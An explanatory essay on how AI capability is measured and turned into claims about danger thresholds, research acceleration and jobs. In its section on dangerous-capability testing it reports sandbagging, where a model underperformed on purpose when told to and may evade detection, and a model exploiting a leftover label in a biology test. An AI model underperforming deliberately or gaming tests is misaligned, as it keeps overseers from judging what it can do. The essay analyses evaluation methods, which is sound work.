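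The new collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

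A likely reason is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, works best when a program can check the answer, and it has produced large gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how fast models are improving at tasks that are harder to check.

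The models' failure to design a useful test is also hard to express as a time horizon. METR could time a person doing the same task, but the models might fail for reasons unrelated to how long it takes. If they can't tell which questions are worth asking, a shorter version of the task wouldn't help them.

### Clean tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the original study provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Its tasks were scored automatically, involved no cooperation with others, rarely penalised a single mistake and took place in settings that didn't change unless the agent acted. METR had itself listed these differences from real work and rated its tasks for messiness. On the messier half, no model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

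METR doesn't dispute that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and it acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. But agents with a low success rate on messy tasks can still be improving rapidly at them, so Witkin's preferred result would be a better guide to what agents could do in early 2025 than to what they would be able to do later.

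He also criticises the human times because many of the testers came through the professional networks of METR's employees, there were only about three successful timings per task, and hourly pay gave people a reason to work slowly. The sample is small, but the complaint about pay is weaker because testers could also earn bonuses for finishing quickly, including one for beating everyone else's time. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, but because its testers, like the agents, come to each task without the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

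Witkin's other concern is that models may have seen solutions during training, since solutions were public for about a third of the tasks in the largest source collection. METR's March analysis is somewhat reassuring, because most models' 50% horizons barely changed when METR excluded the public tasks. Opus 4.6 was the exception. Most of its advantage came from a few machine-learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

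#### Sixteen minutes inside OpenAI

Internal data from AI companies now allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI reported October success rates for its agents of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, which is enough to draw a curve like METR's. If the typical task lies near the middle of each range, β is about 0.66, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

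In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He gives about nine minutes for Google. He compares these figures with 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark results, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

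Part of this gap arises because the scales are based on different groups of people. METR's times are for somebody new to the project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. So a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four to explain, which messy tasks could account for. Naam's longer horizons are also projections for recent models, not METR measurements.

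His comparison is still a strong argument against applying a benchmark horizon directly to office work. METR agrees, and says on its website that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. The January note adds that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before automation is worthwhile, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated. An agent that needs half as many corrections may fail in more complicated ways, so each correction takes longer.

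### One scale for many benchmarks

Human working time is only one way to measure difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, works out the difficulty of whole benchmarks from AI models' own scores. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

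A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. Because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, Epoch's index can compare even two models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 would score 50%, 73% and 88%. The two gains in capability are equal on the index, although the second adds fewer points to the score. This is sensible when a test has few hard questions left, but the equality comes from the formula, and a different curve would give different distances between the same models.

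Naam reports that, among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. A gain of 20 points would then mean four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. People use this rule to estimate horizons that METR can't yet measure, which assumes that the relationship holds beyond the models it is based on. The agreement between the two measures is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on well-defined, easily scored tasks and would miss the same weaknesses.

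A single number is useful for following overall progress, but it can't show where two models differ. For example, the index doesn't show the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a model's ability as a profile of many levels instead of a single one. An AI model uses written rubrics to rate each question on 18 scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of particular subjects. The ratings start at 0, for no demand. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

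An invented example with two of the scales shows why this can matter:

| | Reasoning | Specialist knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Demands of a logic puzzle | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Demands of a question on tax law | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The averages imply that the model has the same good chance at both questions. The profile predicts that it will probably solve the puzzle but fail the tax law question, because strong reasoning doesn't make up for missing knowledge. A developer can also use the profile to see what to improve, and a user can see that supplying the relevant legislation might help.

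The developers tested 15 language models and found that demand profiles predicted success on individual questions, including questions from benchmarks that the prediction software had not been trained on. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. For example, a test of logical reasoning may also require a lot of specialist knowledge.

The profiles have weaknesses. People chose the scales and wrote the rubrics, so the profiles will leave out any demand that matters to AI systems but that nobody thought of. The 50% point is also a choice, like the response probability in a literacy survey. Most of the evidence comes from single questions rather than projects that take an agent hours, and in those projects a model can have every skill it needs and still lose track of the plan. Eighteen numbers are too many for a headline, but they are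 likely to be more useful than one for deciding whether to give a model a particular task.

### Are tasks that are hard for people hard for AI?

Time horizons depend on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI systems. This is broadly true across METR's task collection, where success rates fall as human times rise, but much less true of individual tasks. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, and a user could barely tell from a task's human time which group it belonged to.

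The assumption can fail badly across different kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on it. The January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with around two hours for software tasks. Ord gives simple spatial reasoning as an example of something people do quickly and AI systems often couldn't do, and routine mathematics as an example of the reverse.

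Price is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Better-paid jobs should take engineers longer, so a time horizon based on these jobs would have no clear meaning. The January note leaves the result unexplained.

Some of the errors make AI look less capable than it is. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, points out that by February 2026 agents had produced imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Each would take a person weeks or months, far beyond any horizon METR had measured. These jobs have unusually precise specifications, and an agent can keep testing its work against them.

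A horizon is therefore most reliable for tasks like the ones used to estimate it. A buyer who wants an agent to fill in web forms would learn more from testing it on 20 of those forms than from a 12-hour horizon on software tasks.

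## How do task results become findings about dangerous capabilities?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they describe levels of dangerous capability in words and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

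No single test measures all of this, so testers choose tasks as proxies, and the company decides whether the results show that the model has the capability. If it decides they do, it has to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model and, in this case, during development too.

Because safeguards take time to build, a company can also set an alert level below the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does in its Frontier Safety Framework. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks but not the dangerous level, and it sped up its work on safeguards. The faster models improve, the wider the gap between the two levels must be. If scores rise by three points a month and the safeguards take four months to build, the alert level has to be at least 12 points below the dangerous level, or 18 if the company tests only every two months.

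Safeguards limit what users can do with a model, but the underlying capability remains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Testers who want to know what a model can do therefore often switch such safeguards off.

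### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI based this on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and continued testing. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

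OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the launch announcement from OpenAI give these results, among others:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 known flaws, with partial credit) | 100% | 78.5% |
| A newer version with 20 recent flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym (869 tasks, no partial credit) | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench (22 tasks, nearly all with unknown flaws) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
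| FrontierCyber (run by the security company Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Astra may have learned about the flaws during training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built the newer version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, so the 39% score on that version is better evidence of what Astra can do with unfamiliar software.

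The most direct evidence came from two trials on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to take control. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts later realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also broke into a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

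These trials show that Astra could do this to two targets, but the definition refers to "many" systems. Irregular, which tested Astra independently, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Differences in set-up may partly explain the disagreement, since OpenAI let Astra direct up to 64 other agents at once. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable because a browser and an operating system are very different targets and both are hard to attack, but generalising from two systems to many was a judgment.

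### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI also treats Astra as High, the level below Critical, for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests whether models can spot and fix problems in laboratory work. It bases its thresholds on how well human experts did on the same questions.

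| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a capable model can score poorly. It therefore counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on what the model could score. Counting them this way changes the verdict only on the test of unwritten knowledge. Judging by the percentages, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and refused or avoided 16.

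Another approach is to leave refusals out, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did in its own tests of Astra. That would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. Astra would fall below the threshold only if it could have correctly answered fewer than 10 of the 16 questions it refused.

Three of the four results were above their thresholds, so OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution. It says further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. For the Critical level, it used four other tests, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI also ran three of these tests on a version of Astra trained not to refuse. No result reached its threshold, so the company concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical for biology. These thresholds were preliminary and based partly on expert opinion. In the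 closest result, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

### What a failure proves

OpenAI used successes to conclude that Astra had reached one level and failures to conclude that it hadn't reached another. Failures are usually weaker evidence. A model that succeeds at a task that faithfully represents a capability has that capability, but a model that fails may either lack it or have been given poor prompts or too small a budget, or have held back on purpose.

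Suppose a tester initially gives a model a 50% chance of having a capability. A capable model passes the test if the prompts and software are good enough, the budget is large enough and it isn't holding back. If each condition holds with probability c, independently of the others, a capable model passes with probability e = c³. An incapable model passes only through a fault in the test, with probability f. After the test,

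$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{e}{e+f} \qquad\quad P(\text{capable} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{1-e}{(1-e)+(1-f)}$$

| Chance that each condition holds (c) | Chance of a false pass (f) | Chance the model is capable after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% | 3% |
| 90% | 30% | 71% | 28% |

If each condition holds 90% of the time, a model that passes is almost certainly capable, but a failure still leaves more than a one in five chance that the model is capable. A failure is strong evidence only when the testers are almost certain that all three conditions hold. A pass can also be weak evidence if the model may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut, as the last row shows. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because trial versions of a model had used a label left in the software to work out how many answers were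 correct.

Testers can improve prompts and raise budgets, but they can't easily tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. With any cut score between those figures, the instruction would have reversed the verdict. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does weaken any argument that relies on low scores alone.

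### Eight tasks out of twelve

Suppose a model solves 8 of 12 tasks that stand in for a dangerous capability. What this shows depends on how the tasks relate to each other and to the capability.

If the tasks are alternatives, any one of which would be enough to cause the harm, one genuine success shows that the model has the capability, and the four failures don't matter. The main doubt is whether the eight successes are genuine. If each independently has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all eight are false is one in 100 million. But if a single fault, such as leaked answers, could affect them all, that chance might be as high as 10%.

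If all twelve tasks are necessary steps in the attack, a model that fails four of them can't complete it by itself under the test conditions. The main doubt is then whether the failures are genuine. With a 20% chance that each failure is false, the chance that all four are false is 0.16% if they are independent, but up to 20% if they have a common cause, such as a small token budget. Even if all four are genuine, someone who can do those steps could use the model for the other eight. An attack completed this way wouldn't count towards a threshold for autonomous attacks, but the model might still cross a threshold for helping people.

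If the tasks are a random sample of a larger group, solving 8 of 12 gives an estimated success rate of 67% for the whole group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 90%. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would score 8 or more about one time in five, and a model that can solve 80% of them would score 8 or less about as often. If the alert level is 50% and the dangerous level is 80%, the result can't show with confidence whether the model has reached either level.

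Real thresholds combine these cases. Meeting either of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical is enough, "many" systems calls for a sample, and a complete attack requires every step to succeed. Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber can still be alarming because an attacker can choose the targets where it works. An attacker can also often try again. In another of Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average but solved nine of the ten tasks at least once.

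### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August Claude led about a quarter of the measured work under human oversight, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

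The other way is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, so that one year brings two years' progress. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough. The dispute in November 2026 was about whether this doubling had happened:

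| Published | Judgment by | Subject | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Progress up to mid-July | Faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR | The same period | Plausibly crossed |
| 5 November | METR | Progress as of October | About twice as fast, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 times |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 alone | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Expected future models and overall progress | Met |

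METR's two judgments come from its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress up to July had sped up by a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Even so, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

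The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to settle the question. For October, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by the blogger thezvi, concluded from the October assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

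The factor also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% faster, a factor of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5. The index may also exaggerate real progress because its tasks are easy to check. But an earlier estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models, so a test of public models alone would have missed part of the acceleration.

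METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. If that is right, automation easily accounts for a "substantial part". In informal polls, some employees said AI let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a small, coarse staff survey to support its February conclusion about the same kind of risk.

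Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about expected progress. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This makes sense for a safety threshold, since benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

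Anthropic also removed from METR's public assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their AI development too. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence the public has to rely on the judgment of METR and Anthropic.

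### Crossing a threshold out of caution

Some findings of low risk depend on a model's inability to do harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not their training or safeguards. If so, the finding may not hold for a more capable model. The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

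This is one reason to act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did in August. Another is that missing a dangerous capability can do far more harm than a false alarm. If safeguards cost $50 million in delays and lost business, and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous, they are worth adopting when the chance of danger exceeds 1%, so a company that waited until it was 95% sure would act far too late.

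Caution has drawbacks for other people too. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including network defence and some work unrelated to security. Treating every borderline model as dangerous also makes the label less informative, because outsiders can't tell a demonstrated capability from one the company couldn't rule out.

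A company under commercial pressure may also change a capability threshold as its models approach it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before its models reached the third level. In May 2025 the company released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

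Changing the tests can change how capable a model must be to reach a threshold, even if the policy stays the same. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold for High, because models may have become too good for the tests to be informative. That is a legitimate reason, but if the replacements are harder, a model could drop below the threshold without becoming less capable.

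Running the old and new tests side by side shows whether replacing the tests changes the verdict. OpenAI did this when it was retiring two tests for the Critical level in biology. Astra was below the threshold on both the old and new tests, so the verdict stayed the same.

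## What does a share of tasks say about a job?

Researchers usually build claims about jobs from claims about tasks. They list the tasks in an occupation, judge which ones a machine can do, weight the tasks and apply a cut-off above which the whole job counts as automatable. Suppose a payroll clerk has five equally weighted tasks and software can do four of them, which makes the job 80% automatable. The job would count towards the national total of jobs at risk if the cut-off were 70%, but not if it were 90%. With the 70% cut-off, the whole job would count even though software can't do the fifth task, which might be settling a dispute with an employee whose pay is wrong.

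### 47% or 9% of jobs

The best-known estimate predates today's language models. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) put about 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of automation, defined as a probability above 70%. It treated each of 702 occupations as a single unit. Machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and a statistical model used those labels to estimate a probability for every occupation from features such as how much finger dexterity or persuasion the work requires.

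The model's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. The model gave judicial law clerks, whom the researchers had labelled as automatable, a 41% chance. Because the headline figure counts workers, reclassifying one large occupation can change it noticeably.

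Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They estimated risk from the tasks individual workers do, and found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. OnLabor's *New OECD Study Finds Lower Job Threat from Robots* gives the same 9% for the United States, so the difference from the 47% estimate doesn't come from comparing different countries.

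The difference between the two studies' results comes mainly from assessing workers instead of occupations, not from the cut-off, which was 70% in both. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers. 300 of them do only paperwork and have a risk of 96%, while the other 700 also advise clients and have a risk of 66%. The average risk is 75%, so Frey and Osborne's approach would count all 1,000 as high-risk, while a count of individual workers would include only 300. Assessing workers can also raise the total, because an occupation with an average risk of 60% may include some workers above 70%. But in the actual data, far more workers dropped below the cut-off than rose above it.

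Many workers are also close to the cut-off. In a later OECD study of 32 countries, which Center for Jobs summarises, 14% of jobs had at least a 70% chance of automation and another 32% had a 50% to 70% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the OECD could have reported that 46% of jobs were at risk, close to Frey and Osborne's figure.

Judgments about what machines can do have also become outdated. In their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne expected creativity, social intelligence, perception and the handling of objects to limit automation. Businesses now use AI models to write and draw, while robots still handle laundry poorly.

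More recent estimates usually measure "exposure", or how much of the content of a job's tasks AI could do. These scores are hard to interpret. For example, Singulariki's *Research and Development Managers*, which compiles data from the International Labour Organization's 2025 study, reports an average exposure of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the occupation's eight tasks. That is higher than the average for about 77% of the 427 occupations listed, yet about 0% of the eight tasks score high enough to count as exposed. From these figures, a journalist could describe the job as 40% exposed, more exposed than most, or not exposed at all.

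In January 2026, Anthropic published estimates that also account for how often its Claude models succeed. It calculates the share of an occupation that Claude can perform by weighting each task Claude covers by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job. If Claude covered tasks worth 80% of a job and succeeded in 60% of attempts at each, the job would score 48%. This is better than counting every covered task in full, but the success rates come from real use, and Anthropic acknowledges that people tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage.

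### One office, four percentages

A percentage in a headline about AI and work may refer to the tasks AI could do, the tasks people use it for, the hours it saves or the jobs that disappear. These can differ widely even within one workplace. In an accounts office with ten staff, for example, AI might be able to do 60% of the tasks, while staff use it for only 30%. If the tasks they use it for take up 20% of the office's working hours and AI halves that time, it saves 10% of the hours, equivalent to one person's job. The firm might cut that job, keep all ten people and clear a backlog, or hire an eleventh because cheaper accounts attract more clients.

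Even exposure ratings and recorded use don't fully match. O*NET, the standard American task list, contains 19,265 occupation-specific tasks. According to Singulariki's *The task explorer*, researchers rated 2,702 of them (14%) as directly exposed to language models, and 3,440 (18%) have some recorded AI use. People therefore use AI for at least 738 tasks that weren't rated as directly exposed.

Usage figures often have a denominator that readers don't expect. Claims Journal (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude followed "automation patterns", which often meant delegating whole tasks. The 77% is a share of traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, not of the companies' work. A company that used Claude for 1% of its work and automated 77% of that use would have automated less than 1% of its work.

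The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day they worked themselves. Agents accounted for about 76% of the combined hours. This doesn't mean that agents did 76% of the research or saved anyone that much time, because an agent can spend hours on a failed attempt or on an experiment nobody would have run before.

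OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer to one version of the question was 40% of their team's headcount. This figure measures how much they value the agents and is not a forecast that 40% of them will lose their jobs.

Evidence about jobs themselves is mixed. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Snap cut its planned headcount as soon as AI was generating 65% of its code, and that employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% from its late-2022 peak. The timing alone doesn't show how much of that fall AI caused. Anthropic, where AI writes an even larger share of the code, grew from 940 employees to 5,300 between the end of 2024 and September 2026. The Epoch AI researcher who forecast when AI would be able to do three of their own work tasks did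 not expect to lose their job as a result.

### When a fifth of the work can't shrink

Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week, and AI can do 32 of those hours' work instantly. The other eight hours are for meetings, decisions and checks that take as long as before. The same work now takes eight hours instead of 40, so it goes five times faster. No improvement in the AI's part can make it go faster than that, because the AI's part already takes no time. In general, if AI does a share a of the hours s times as fast,

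$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of hours AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula uses a share of hours, and a share of tasks can be a very poor substitute. The system described earlier passed 78% of a benchmark's tasks, but those tasks accounted for only 13% of the human working hours. Even if the system did them instantly, the full set of tasks would be finished only about 15% faster.

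The remaining part can also grow. If somebody has to spend four extra hours a week checking the AI's output, the 40-hour job takes 12 hours and the speed-up falls from 5 to 3.3. Something similar seems to have happened at many software firms. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) reports on a study by Chen and Stratton, which covered more than 700 firms according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). With coding agents, developers produced 30% more code, but the amount of finished software didn't rise significantly, and review times went up from 7 days to 10.5. Chen and Stratton found no significant job losses. Human review also became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

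The usual reply is that people reorganise their work around what AI does well. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that engineers could concentrate on the hardest 10% of the code or supervise AI models, and that a company might want more engineers because each would achieve more (The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code*). Anthropic similarly argued in a 2026 essay, quoted on the blog skybrian, that even if Claude never develops good judgment about research, people who spend most of their time setting its direction can steer far more work than before.

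This argument is right about output per person, but it doesn't by itself raise the limit on the speedup. A worker who spends all 40 hours on what used to take eight gets five times as much done, as the formula predicts. To exceed that limit, the worker has to use additional AI work to replace some of the hours that supposedly couldn't shrink. For example, a researcher might once have spent eight hours planning an experiment because programming it took another 32. If the programming no longer takes any time, four hours on a rough plan and ten automated variations might give an equally good answer, and the work would go ten times faster. AI code review could ease the shortage of human reviewers in the same way.

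So the fivefold limit applies to a fixed way of working, and few jobs are done the same way for several years. But the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had evidently not reorganised enough to turn extra code into extra software. Reorganisation can also just move the bottleneck. OpenAI warned in September that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast its researchers can run experiments, however quickly agents write the code.

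### Who wrote the code?

Reports from AI companies in 2026 included several percentages that look comparable and aren't:

| Claim | Percentage of what | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September | "Contributions" to the company's code, which Anthropic doesn't define | Anthropic, from internal records |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August | The research and development work that Anthropic measured | Anthropic's own models, from internal messages and documents |
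| About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human in September | Proposed changes to the code | Google DeepMind |

The 90% figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that a contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that the prospectus doesn't say how much of Claude's code was used without human edits. No outside party has verified the figure, which also serves as advertising for a coding agent that Anthropic sells.

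Earlier figures suggest that the definition of AI-written code matters. Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. The Next Web's 2026 figure was 80%, and by September the figure was over 90% again. Claude is unlikely to have got worse at programming in between, so Anthropic was probably counting different things.

The 90% is Claude's share of the code, not its share of the engineering. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, which a count of who wrote the code leaves out. Nor does the 90% mean that Anthropic could manage with a tenth of its engineers or that it gets ten times as much done.

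The volume of code is no better as a measure of output. According to the prospectus, the daily volume per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the number of engineers grew as fast as the total staff, the company was adding roughly 250 times as much code each day as in 2024. METR, however, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic in October was about twice as fast as before, and even that increase may not all be due to AI. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

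Still, a large increase in code probably means some increase in research. Anthropic had earlier reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, agrees that eight times the code isn't eight times the research, but calculates that standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. A simple formula of this kind is

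$$\text{output} = (\text{code})^{w} \times (\text{other work})^{1-w}$$

where w is the importance of code. If w is one third and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. Kwa's result requires each line to be as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025, which is a big assumption about code that an AI produces in bulk. Others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

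Google DeepMind's figures look much less impressive than Anthropic's, partly because they measure something different. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report. Yet agents handled only 11.9% of proposed changes on full delegation, up from 7.5% in April. The rest needed a person to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because an AI can write nearly every line of a change while a person tells it what to fix.

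A single correction may be enough to put a change in the 88% group, so that figure isn't the share of the work that people did. A person checked every change before release, including those in the 11.9%. The same data could support a headline that humans are still needed for nearly nine changes in ten, or one that full delegation rose by more than half in five months.

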